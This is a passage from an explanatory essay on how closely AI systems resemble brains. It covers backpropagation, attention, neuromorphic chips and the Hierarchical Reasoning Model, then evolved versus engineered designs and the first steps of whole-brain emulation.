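Sutton concludes from chess, Go, speech and vision that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough, he argues, comes from a general method, search or learning, that can use the growing supply of cheap computing power. He says it is a mistake to build in "how we think we think".

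An obvious objection is that AI succeeded by copying people's neurons after attempts to copy their reasoning had failed. The most successful recent systems are neural networks, whose basic units came from a model of the brain. In the 2010s, neural networks replaced most of Jelinek's statistical methods, as they had already replaced hand-designed features in vision.

The objection does not apply to Deep Blue or the hidden Markov model, both of which won without neural networks. It also does not refute most of Sutton's argument, because he was criticizing attempts to build the contents of thought into AI systems. Chess programmers could not inspect a grandmaster's neurons, so they copied what players said about their own thinking. A general learning method borrowed from the brain would satisfy Sutton, who wants AI systems that "can discover like we can".

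Large language models draw on both traditions. Like Tangora, they assign probabilities to the next word given the words before it, a task Jelinek's group adopted for engineering reasons. But they use a neural network instead of a table of counts, and they use many thousands of earlier words instead of two.

### How backpropagation works

A network with two weights is enough to show the method. The input x is multiplied by weight u and passed to a hidden unit, whose output is h = f(ux). This output is multiplied by weight v to give the answer y = vh. As before, f leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. If the right answer is t, the error is E = ½(y − t)². Suppose x = 1, u = 0.5, v = 2 and t = 2.

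1. Running the network forwards gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. The answer is too low by 1, so y − t = −1.
2. The effect of v on the error is (y − t) × h = −0.5. The minus sign means that a larger v would reduce the error.
3. To find the hidden unit's effect, the program sends the error back through the same connection: (y − t) × v = −2.
4. It multiplies this by the slope of f, which is 1 here, and by x to get the effect of u, which is −2.
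5. It subtracts a tenth of each effect from the weights, so v becomes 2.05 and u becomes 0.7. The answer is now 1.435, which is closer to 2.

In a large network each hidden unit sends signals to many others, so the program adds up the errors that come back from all of them. One backward pass gives the effect of every weight on the network's error, even if there are billions of weights.

### Do brains use backpropagation?

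Synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the activity of the neurons they connect, which resembles part of step 2. Step 3 is harder to match to the brain because signals generally cross a synapse in one direction, so the error would need a separate route back with the same strength as the forward synapse. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, made this kind of objection in 1989. Neurons would also have to keep error signals separate from ordinary ones.

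In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the two routes do not need to match. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the networks still learned. In the example above, a feedback weight of 1 instead of 2 would push u in the right direction, but by less. A negative feedback weight would push u the wrong way at first, but during training the forward weights tend to align with the feedback weights. This method works in small networks, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that it and several other biologically plausible methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet.

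Supporters of the idea, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have since suggested that the cortex's many feedback connections slightly change neurons' activity, and that these changes guide learning at synapses. Some animal evidence is consistent with this. Valerio Francioni and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained mice to turn an image on a screen by raising the activity of some neurons and lowering that of others. Signals in the neurons' upper branches had opposite signs in the two groups, as expected if each neuron receives its own correction. Disrupting those signals impaired learning.

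The mouse experiment is evidence against the view that the brain broadcasts only one general signal of success or failure, as dopamine neurons roughly do when a reward is better or worse than expected. But learning rules other than backpropagation also use corrections specific to each neuron. Zador and colleagues add that brains are very good at linking an outcome to events some time earlier, which networks with feedback loops still do inefficiently. Brains must work out which synapses to change, but nobody has shown that they do it by backpropagation.

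### How attention works

Attention, the main operation in a transformer, began as a fix for a problem in translation software. Early translation networks encoded each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers and lost details from long ones. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use every word of the original while it produced each word of the translation. Three years later, researchers at Google built the transformer around this operation.

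A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. From this list it calculates three shorter ones, using weights learned in training: a query (what this token is looking for), a key (what it offers to others) and a value (the information it passes on). The model multiplies the query of token i by the key of token j, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

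where d is the length of the lists. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output for token i is the average of the values, weighted by these shares.

In the sentence "The kettle whistled because it boiled", a model updating its representation of "it" might give "kettle", "whistled" and "because" scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the other words are ignored for simplicity, the shares are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The new representation of "it" then consists largely of information from "kettle". A large model does this kind of calculation many times in parallel in each layer.

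Zador and colleagues describe attention networks as "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain. When a person attends to something, neurons that respond to it often become more active and others less active, which is also a kind of weighting. The attention equation is close to one in some models of how brains retrieve memories. But a transformer keeps an exact record of the keys and values for all the text it is working on, whereas people forget the wording of a sentence soon after they hear it.

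| Part of a language model | Known counterpart in the brain |
|---|---|
| Units that add up weighted inputs | Yes, though neurons are far more complicated |
| Learning by changing the strengths of connections | Yes |
| A separate correction for each unit | Some evidence in mice |
| Errors sent back through the forward weights | None known |
| Giving some inputs more weight than others, depending on the context | Yes, in selective attention |
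| An exact record of the keys and values for earlier text | None known |

### Neuromorphic chips

Efficiency is the main reason to copy more of the brain's mechanism. Zador and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. That is more than 170 times the energy a 20-watt brain uses in 32 years, which is about 5.6 megawatt-hours. The brain uses so little partly because a neuron needs much more energy to spike than to stay silent, and typical neurons in the cortex may fire less than once a second.

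Neuromorphic hardware imitates some of these features. According to Intel, its Loihi 2 chips communicate by spikes, only when there is something to send, and combine memory with computing. Intel's Hala Point machine, delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, contains 1,152 of these chips and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Live in the Future, a technology website, says each chip uses about one watt, which works out to about a million neurons per watt. The brain has more than 4 billion per watt, and its neurons are more complicated, although the chip's neurons can run faster.

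Neuromorphic chips have succeeded most clearly in small devices that wait for something to happen. The Speck vision chip uses 0.42 milliwatts when nothing moves and 0.70 when something does, so an AA battery could power it for about six months. BrainChip's Akida, another low-power chip, went into a platform for wearable devices in 2026. Intel claims efficiency gains of more than tenfold on small tasks of this kind and says the telecoms company Ericsson is testing its Loihi 2 chip for managing networks. When Hala Point was delivered, IT-Online described neuromorphic language models as still in research.

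IBM's NorthPole chip suggests that the brain's most important feature for larger models is keeping memory beside the circuits that do arithmetic. NorthPole copies this feature but does not use spikes. Live in the Future reports that when running a language model with 3 billion weights, NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the graphics chip closest to it in response speed. This comparison favors NorthPole, because graphics chips use less energy per word when they handle many requests together and respond more slowly. Still, the gain came from copying the brain's placement of memory without copying the rest of the neuron.

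### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which describes a small "brain-inspired" network that became popular online. It has one module for slow, high-level planning and another for fast, detailed calculation, modelled on brain regions that work at different speeds. The network has only 27 million weights and was trained on about 1,000 examples. The paper reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

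ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it had kept private and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 percent, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. That was impressive for such a small network, but larger systems did better.

The testers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, and performance barely changed. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop, little discussed in the original paper, in which the model feeds its result back into itself several times to refine it. Much of the model's score also depended on training on the example grids from the same puzzles it was tested on, so it had learned little that carried over from one puzzle to another.

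Later work also suggests that the separate modules are inessential. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with one network of about 7 million weights that refines its own answers. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize gave the work its top paper award for 2025. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) concludes that this network can match or beat more complex hierarchical designs. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the separate modules as inessential. Other changes described in that paper raised the original model's accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 percent.

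Repeated processing is also common in brains, and Zador's group had complained that language models neglect it, so the part that worked was arguably brain-like too. But engineers had used feedback loops in networks for decades, and only experiments that removed one part at a time showed that the loop mattered rather than the hierarchy.

### Companies seeking brain-like efficiency

People learn from far less language than today's models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out what children see and touch, and what evolution built into their brains.

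Several companies hope to narrow it, including Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that it raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power. Despite the name, its founders do not plan to copy the brain closely. Aidan Smith, a co-founder who previously worked at the brain-implant company Neuralink, calls the brain an "existence proof" that other learning methods are possible. The company is also writing software, unrelated to the brain, to get more work out of Nvidia's chips.

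Flourish follows biology more closely. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that the company raised $500 million to study real neurons in detail and build AI that could run on about as much power as a laptop. These sums show that investors take the idea seriously, but not that it works. Flapping Airplanes had no product on sale in October 2026.

### How closely today's AI resembles the brain

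The leading developers publish little about their models' designs, but what they have disclosed points to transformers. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", and Google described Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as a transformer with a mixture of experts, in which a small network selects which parts of the model to use for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek does publish its designs, and its V3 model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. The leading models of late 2026 are very probably still transformers trained by backpropagation.

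These models resemble people most at the level of task, though they do not yet cover everything that people can do.

Language models work on some of the same principles as brains. Both learn by adjusting connections and spread what they know across many units. Some models also use only some of their experts at a time, which is a little like the sparse activity of the cortex, although developers adopted this design to save computation. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to improve models' reasoning, came partly from research on how animals learn from rewards.

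The models' mechanisms are much less like the brain's. The models run on clocked digital chips, learn by a method that no one has found in a brain, and use an exact record of earlier text. Neuromorphic chips are more like the brain, but developers do not train leading models on them. Some developers have begun to replace most of a transformer's attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text, as Alibaba did in Qwen3-Next in 2025. This is closer to human memory, but the purpose was to reduce the computation needed to process long texts.

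None of these systems copies a brain in detail. Only brain simulation is meant to do that, and it starts from measurements of a nervous system rather than from a collection of text.

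## Why engineered and evolved designs differ, and how far the pattern can be trusted

In flight, transport, vision and computing, engineers have often kept the principle behind an organism's ability but changed the mechanism. One reason is that engineers and evolution work under different constraints. An engineer can plan ahead, start from scratch and order parts from anywhere.

### Vogel's constraints on evolution

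Vogel lists lack of foresight as one of the main limits on natural selection. Selection does not preserve a feature that only later generations will need. Some Mexican fish that live in dark caves lost their eyes over many generations, and they would be blind if a flood carried them into a sunlit river.

Evolution also has great difficulty making anything but small changes. Flounders descend from fish that swam upright. When their ancestors began lying on one side on the seabed, one eye faced the sand, and over many generations it moved to the upper side of the head. A young flounder still starts life with an eye on each side, and one eye migrates as the fish grows. An engineer would probably have flattened the fish from top to bottom, like a skate, and left the eyes where they were.

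Small steps lead to lock-in, in which an inferior design persists because replacing it would take too many changes at once. In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the light-sensitive cells. Vertebrates can't acquire the octopus's arrangement from it, since innovations almost never pass between distant branches of the family tree. The Wrights, by contrast, could use the car makers' work on petrol engines. Engineers face lock-in too, as with the width of railway tracks, but they can replace a bad standard if someone pays for it.

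Many parts of an organism have several jobs. A bird's wing provides both lift and power, and may also have to attract a mate or shelter chicks. A change that helps with one job can make the wing worse at another. In Live Science's *Simply Copying Nature is No Way to Succeed at Inventing*, the materials engineer David Taylor calls separating lift from power the crucial step towards aircraft. He advises inventors to begin by imitating nature and then abandon its methods.

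Finally, organisms must use local materials. Every cell can handle metal atoms, and some marine worms harden their jaws with zinc or copper salts, but Vogel knows of no organism that contains metal in the form engineers use. Engineers use more than 350 types of polymer (materials made of long-chain molecules), while organisms rely on two broad types, proteins and polysaccharides (Vincent, 2007, *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?*).

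Taylor adds that evolution tolerates far more failure than engineers can. A wild monkey has about a 2 percent chance of breaking any given bone in a year. A car with 5,000 parts that failed at that rate would need 100 repairs a year. Car makers aim for about one failure per million parts per year, or one failure every 200 years for the same car.

### Growth and coincidental resemblance

Organisms also have to grow. In Vogel (2000), in *Rhino horns and paper cups*, development is described as an "information-starved process", because a simple string of genetic code has to produce a complicated three-dimensional body. Shapes that come from repeating one instruction are therefore common in nature. A snail enlarges its shell by adding material at the edge. If it adds more on one side than the other, the shell coils into a spiral that follows

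r = e^(aθ)

where r is the distance from the centre, θ is the angle through which the spiral has turned, and a sets how quickly it widens. The shell keeps the same proportions at every size, so the snail needs no new plan as it grows.

Engineers like cones for a different reason. Cones fit inside one another, so paper cups stack and a conical bearing gets tighter when someone presses it into place. Vogel concludes that a machine can resemble an organism because someone copied the organism, because both face the same physics, or by coincidence. He thinks shared physics explains most resemblances, but he finds decent evidence of copying for a few inventions, such as barbed wire, streamlined bodies, earphones and rayon.

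These explanations also apply to AI. Image-recognition networks developed stripe detectors like those in the visual cortex, though no one copied them from the brain. This is probably because both have to make sense of the same kinds of scenes.

### Close imitation and what engineers can still learn

Vogel writes that close imitation of nature "has had no glorious history". His main example is spider silk, which enthusiasts call better than steel or Kevlar. By his figures, silk can bear about as much tension as a steel wire of the same thickness, and Kevlar almost twice as much. Breaking a kilogram of silk takes more than five times as much energy as breaking a kilogram of Kevlar, but mainly because silk stretches so far. Silk gives back only 35 percent of that energy when it recoils, which is ideal for a web because a fly that hits it does not bounce out. Zimmer (1998), reviewing one of Vogel's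 books, notes that silk heats up as it stretches, and that a single thread cools quickly but a thick parachute cord made of silk might snap.

Vogel still wants engineers to study organisms, because evolved designs are the only large body of technology that people did not invent. Engineers usually make things stiff, for example, while many organisms benefit from being flexible. A daffodil's stem resists bending but twists easily, so the flower turns to face downwind, which reduces its drag by 30 percent. A designer could use that idea in a lamp post without copying the rest of the daffodil.

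He also suggests that if organisms and engineers use the same scheme, it is probably a good one. That seems reasonable when they use it for the same purpose, but his own example of the cone shows that their purposes may differ.

### The Bristol study of bird wings

If evolution works under so many constraints, many organisms should fall short of the best possible design. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with bird wings. They collected images of 1,139 fully spread wings from 36 of the 41 orders of living birds and reduced each to an outline. Two measurements captured about three-quarters of the variation: how broad a wing is for its length, and whether it is broader towards the tip or the base.

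By changing these measurements in even steps, they generated a grid of 506 possible wings that extended 20 percent beyond the range of real birds. They discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves and scored the rest in four ways. One score was the aspect ratio,

aspect ratio = R² / S

where R is the wing's length and S is its area. Long, narrow wings score highly and make flight cheaper. The other scores measured how the wing's area is spread along its length, which affects tight turns; how readily the wing becomes unstable when it tilts, which helps with sudden manoeuvres; and how pointed the tip is. A pointed tip reduces drag, while a broad one gives more lift for a quick take-off.

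For birds that need several of these abilities at once, the researchers ranked wing shapes by whether any other shape did better on one score without doing worse on another. They added the real birds only after scoring the possible wings, so they did not have to assume that any bird's wing was well designed.

Hummingbirds and birds that catch insects in the air came close to the best shapes for agile flight. Penguins did well too, although they use their wings to swim. Most other birds, including most songbirds, fell short. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers were on average only about 65 percent similar to the shape with the best aspect ratio. They did slightly worse, at about 60 percent, on a combination of turning ability and low drag. Walters and colleagues suggest that even longer, thinner wings would make it too hard to take off and land. Albatrosses already find both difficult without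 wind, and they have to land to nest.

The albatross result is less surprising than it sounds. The aspect ratio rises as a wing gets narrower, and the score includes no penalty for added weight or risk of breaking. The best shape was therefore almost certain to fall outside the range of real wings, in the part of the grid that the researchers had added. The outlines also leave out body size and the wing's curvature, and birds spread their wings fully for only a small part of each beat.

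Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) avoided one of these problems in *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* by including resistance to breaking when they scored the forewings of bees, wasps, ants and sawflies. The 298 real wings still clustered among shapes with only moderate performance.

Benton Walters, who led the bird study, said in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* that for many birds "good enough is good enough". Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, rejects the general view that evolution settles for good enough. He argues that no organism can be best at everything at once, so a part that looks mediocre may belong to a well-balanced whole. He cites research which found that the veins of tomato plants struck the best available balance between the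 total length of the network and the length of each route.

Wing outlines alone cannot settle this disagreement, because under both views most wings should fall short on any single measure. In either case, an engineer can conclude that even a well-adapted wing suits a mix of jobs that an aircraft does not have to do.

### How Vincent and colleagues reached 12 percent

People who doubt the value of copying nature can also cite Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), who reported in *Biomimetics* "only 12% similarity between biology and technology" in the principles each uses to solve problems.

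They began with TRIZ, a method for solving engineering problems that the Russian inventor Genrich Altshuller developed. Altshuller treated a problem as a conflict in which improving one feature makes another worse. For example, a duck's foot needs a large area for paddling but must also be light, and webbing resolves the conflict by adding area with little weight. Altshuller and his colleagues analysed about three million patents and extracted 40 principles that inventors had used to resolve such conflicts. They arranged these principles in a table with 39 engineering features along each side.

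Vincent's group had fewer people and less time, so it simplified the system to six things a solution can change: substance, structure, energy, space, time and information. According to *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV*, a 2026 paper on a later version of the method, the group's biological analysis drew on 500 phenomena and 270 functions. The group then compared how engineers and organisms resolve the same types of conflict, and found that the methods were similar 12 percent of the time.

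For example, insects detect strain in their outer covering through tiny holes that change shape under load. Engineers usually avoid holes because cracks can start there, so they attach a separate strain gauge. The largest difference was in the use of energy. For systems between a micrometre and a few centimetres, engineers solved about 70 percent of problems by changing something about energy, such as heating a mixture to speed up a reaction. Organisms did this no more than 5 percent of the time and relied more on structure and information.

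The 12 percent figure does not measure how often engineers have copied organisms, or how well the copies worked. Vincent took the low figure as a sign that engineers had a lot to learn from biology. The figure also depends on how broadly a researcher defines a method. For example, a strain-sensing hole and a strain gauge could count as similar because both change shape under load. Mongabay's *biomimetics technology that mimcs nature* (2005) reported that Vincent made a comparable distinction about flight, saying that an engineer copies the use of wings but not the bird.

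The data behind the figure are hard to check. Vincent writes in his 2023 paper that he knows of no record of which patents went into Altshuller's table, and of no statistical test of the 40 principles. It would also help to know how much two unrelated catalogues would overlap by chance. The figure is a rough comparison of two collections of solutions, not the probability that AI will resemble a brain.

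### Where copying has worked

Velcro is the best-known success. In 1941 the Swiss engineer George de Mestral returned from a hunting trip with burdock burrs stuck to his trousers and his dog. Under a microscope he saw thousands of tiny hooks on the burrs. According to Zimmer (2025), he could not use the idea until he found nylon, which holds the shape of a hook permanently, and he filed a patent in 1955. Velcro copies the burr's mechanism in a material that no plant produces.

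Fast trains pushed a wave of compressed air through tunnels, which made a boom at the far end. To reduce the boom, the Japanese engineer and birdwatcher Eiji Nakatsu and his colleagues gave the trains a nose shaped like a kingfisher's beak, which enters water with hardly a splash. Air pressure in the tunnels fell by 30 percent.

Some copies of biological designs require many changes. Vincent describes a wasp that drills into wood with a tube made of three sliding parts. Two of them grip the sides of the hole while the third moves forward, so the wasp can drill without pushing hard enough to bend the tube. Engineers at Imperial College London used this mechanism in a steerable probe for brain surgery. The wasp's drill is stiff, but they made the probe from soft plastic so that it could bend around blood vessels. They also used X-ray maps in place of the wasp's sense organs.

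Some of the closest copies are in medicine. Exenatide, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved in 2005, is a synthetic version of a molecule from the saliva of the Gila monster, a venomous lizard. Captopril, a blood pressure drug from 1981, was based on the venom of a Brazilian viper, which makes its victims' blood pressure collapse. Chemists worked out how the venom blocks an enzyme, then designed a smaller molecule that blocks the same enzyme and that people can take as a pill. Copying works well here partly because a drug has to act inside a living body, at the same scale and on the same kinds of molecules as the original.

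Drug makers also use living cells to make their products. Since 1982 diabetics have been able to buy human insulin made by bacteria that carry the human insulin gene. Before that, companies extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Vogel considers the same approach for spider silk, if buyers would pay enough for small quantities. This approach uses biology instead of imitating it, because engineers take over the cell's machinery for making proteins and do not have to build, or even fully understand, a machine like it. Under the definition in *Biomimetics and its tools* (Wanieck, Fayemi and colleagues, 2017), a biomimetic product must work without using the biological system itself, so insulin from bacteria does not count.

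### The survey of 303 projects

These successes are all famous, so they are weak evidence of how often copying works. Jacobs, Nichol and Helms compiled a broader database of 303 biomimetic projects, which Goel, McAdams and Stone (2014) introduced. Wanieck and colleagues report that 28 percent of the projects were on the market, 60 percent were in development, 8 percent were concepts and 2 percent had been abandoned.

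They consider the number on the market rather low and blame the lack of a clear method, the difficulty of working across disciplines and the complexity of biology. EBRC (2026) notes that biologically inspired projects also often lack funding for testing and for expanding production. The process can be slow as well. In one example from EBRC (2026), more than a decade passed before anyone turned a model of how honeybees divide up their foraging into a method for running web servers.

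However, 28 percent is not a success rate, because most of the projects were unfinished. The survey also has no comparison group of ordinary engineering projects. Of the 303 projects, about 85 had reached the market and only about 6 had been dropped. If those were the only projects with a final result, 93 percent had succeeded, which is hard to believe of any kind of invention. The most likely explanation is that most failed projects never got into the database.

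### The four technologies compared

The table applies the four levels of resemblance to the main examples from flight, transport, vision and computing.

| Technology | Same task | Same principle | Same mechanism | Copy in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight: airplane and bird | Partly: both fly, but airplanes cannot perch | Yes | Partly: curved wings, but propellers or jets instead of flapping | No |
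| Land: wheeled vehicle and walking animal | Yes, on suitable ground | Mostly no | No | No |
| Water: ship and fish | Yes | Yes: both push water backwards | No | No |
| Vision: camera and eye | Partly: both form images, but the eye also selects what to send on | Yes, in forming the image | Partly: both use a lens, but they record light differently | No |
| Vision: image-recognition network and visual cortex | Yes, for recognizing objects | Partly: both combine simple features in stages | Mostly no | No |
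| Computing: language model and brain | Yes, for a growing number of tasks | Partly: both learn by adjusting connections | Mostly no | No |

None of these machines copies an organism in detail, but only the wheeled vehicle shares almost nothing with its biological counterpart beyond the task. The strong claim looks right from the last two columns alone, but the column on principles appears to contradict it.

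### How the verdict depends on what counts as a copy

Some people might want to turn this record into a probability. A simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If s of n past cases were copies, the probability that the next one will be a copy is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under the rule, a forecaster treats every possible rate of copying as equally likely before looking at any cases. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one copy and one non-copy, so even a short record can't produce a probability of 0 or 100 percent.

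The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses ten inventions: the fixed wing, the aircraft propeller, the aileron, the wheel, the ship's propeller, the camera, the image-recognition network, the stored-program computer, the chess program and the language model. A strict judge might count an invention as a copy only if its designers took the arrangement of its parts from an organism. Only the image-recognition network qualifies, because Fukushima based its layout on the visual cortex. With one copy in ten, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/12, or 17 percent, chance that the next invention will be a copy.

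A looser count might include any invention that depends on an important idea from an organism. This adds the fixed wing, whose curve Cayley found in a bird, the rook. It also adds the language model and the modern chess program, which use artificial neurons. With four copies in ten, the estimate is 5/12, or 42 percent.

The two judges agree on every historical fact, but the generous judge's probability is about two and a half times the strict judge's. Ten cases would be too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely even if everyone used the same definition. Under the rule's assumptions, the 95 percent range for that rate is about 2 to 41 percent for the strict judge and about 17 to 69 percent for the generous one.

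The cases are not independent either. Three of the generous judge's four copies rely on the same invention, the artificial neuron. Counting those three as one leaves two copies in eight cases, and the probability becomes 3/10, or 30 percent.

### Hand-picked cases and missing failures

The choice of cases matters as much as the definition. People usually discuss aircraft and wheels because they make the argument against copying vivid. The rate of copying would be much higher in a list of medicines and much lower in a list of metal tools. Supporters of biomimetics select cases too. In *Translating from nature to technology*, Klemun, Berkemer and Mikhailova built a database from the "most widely discussed" applications. This is a sensible way to study how successful copying happens, but it cannot show how often copying fails.

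The record also leaves out most of the people who tried and failed. Suppose 100 inventors copy an organism and 5 succeed, while 1,000 try something else and 20 succeed. History books will then contain four times as many successes without copying as with it, even though the copiers were two and a half times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, but nobody has the real ones for flight or any of the other technologies. Without them, the record cannot settle the weak claim that copying is rarely the quickest approach.

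Even knowing what an inventor had in mind may not settle whether a machine is a copy. Taylor describes the German engineer Claus Mattheck, who believed that trees grow extra wood where stress is highest. Mattheck wrote a program that applied this rule to machine parts, and it greatly reduced the stress in them. Taylor doubts that trees grow this way. If Taylor is right, the rule helped engineers even though trees do not follow it.

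A more reliable approach is to ask why a design differs from its living counterpart and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Which constraints shaped the brain, and which apply to computers

Energy is the most obvious constraint on the brain. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and for most of history people could not count on their next meal. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. AI companies must find and pay for that electricity, but they can accept a design that uses thousands of times as much power as a brain if it does valuable work. The brain saves energy by keeping most of its neurons quiet, which makes it a more useful model for a battery-powered hearing aid than for a data centre in this respect.

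The skull also limits the brain's size, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Computers can fill a building, and their parts can be farther apart because their signals travel much faster. A signal moving at 5 metres per second, a plausible speed for a thin nerve fibre, takes 30 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 6,000 kilometres.

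Because neurons fire slowly, the brain can respond quickly only by having huge numbers of them work at once. A modern chip runs at more than a billion cycles a second, so computers could have kept doing one thing at a time. But in the early 2000s chip makers found that faster clocks produced too much heat, and they began adding more processors instead. Large AI models now depend on thousands of chips working in parallel, so computers have become more like the brain in this respect, but for different reasons.

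The genome is too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. It has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or 6 billion bits in all. A brain with 100 billion neurons has at least 100 trillion synapses, and naming the neuron at the far end of one synapse takes about 37 bits. A complete list would need

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 4 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes can therefore specify only general rules for growth, much like the snail's rule for its shell, and experience has to supply much of the rest.

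AI developers also write a fairly short program and leave the rest to training, even though their computers have plenty of storage. But they can copy a trained network's weights exactly onto thousands of machines, whereas every child has to start again because people cannot pass on their synapses.

This makes the limit of one lifetime much tighter for brains. Evolution therefore favoured brains that learn quickly from few examples, and developers have had less need for systems that do. That need would grow if they ran out of useful text, or if they wanted robots to learn from real accidents, which are slow and expensive to collect.

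Although neural networks are engineered, Vogel's more general constraints on evolved designs also apply to them. The Wrights understood what each part of their airplane was for, but nobody designs the inside of a neural network that way. Training changes the weights in small steps, with no plan for what the network will need later. Researchers often find single units in trained networks that respond to several unrelated things, much like evolved parts that have several jobs. The comparison with evolution is not exact, because training calculates which changes should help, and developers can stop, alter the design and start again. Still, these constraints distinguish brains from trained networks much less clearly than they distinguish birds from aircraft.

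## Whole-brain emulation: whether a copied brain could arrive before other advanced AI

A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. Unlike the machines compared so far, it would copy an organism closely. If people built one before any other kind of advanced AI, the first advanced AI would be far more like a brain than any aircraft is like a bird.

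In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which set out the technology needed to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of the field, keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A plain simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, by any means, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail.

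Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. Stanford University's plan for a "digital twin" of the human brain is closer to a simulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists would train the model on data they plan to collect over five years.

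### From a preserved brain to a running one

The first step in copying a brain destroys it. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. The pictures show the shape of each cell but little of its chemistry. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a newer method called expansion microscopy, which fills the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. The tissue swells to about twenty times its original size, so technicians can see synapses with ordinary light microscopes and use dyes to show which proteins are present.

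Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice to produce a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the synapses between them. The software sometimes splits one neuron or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. This can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the work about eightyfold.

A connectome is like a diagram of an artificial neural network that shows which units are connected but leaves out what each unit does with its inputs and how the network learns. The third step is therefore to learn the rules by which neurons respond and change, mostly by recording living ones. One of the simplest rules in use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

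τ × dV/dt = −V + input

Here V is how far the neuron's voltage is above its resting level, t is time, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. If τ is 20 milliseconds and no more input arrives, V falls by 63 percent in 20 milliseconds, so signals have to arrive close together to have much effect. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and V drops back to its resting level. Each receiving neuron then gets a positive or negative input, depending on the type of synapse.

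That rule covers only what happens over milliseconds. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong forum user djbinder, treats learning as the critical uncertainty. Synapses change in strength over minutes and hours, and they form and disappear over days and weeks. This chemistry also depends on sleep, stress and hormones. A full-resolution scan destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse a day later to see how it changed.

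The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. A million measurements might cost $100 million and 100 million measurements $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. If the rules for how neurons change were slightly wrong, the emulation might still think coherently, but its moods, learning and personality could drift from the original's, as if it were taking drugs.

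Finally, a computer loads the map, applies the rules repeatedly in tiny time steps, and exchanges signals with a real or virtual body.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap rests on the hypothesis that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules they follow would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole thinks.

The economist Robin Hanson built on this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). He argued that people could move a mind to a computer the way they move an old game to a new machine, by writing a program that reproduces the old machine's basic operations, without knowing how the game works. He also expected ordinary AI to progress slowly. AI researchers had told him that their specialities had covered about 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, the whole distance would take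 two to four centuries, so emulation could come first even if it took most of a century.

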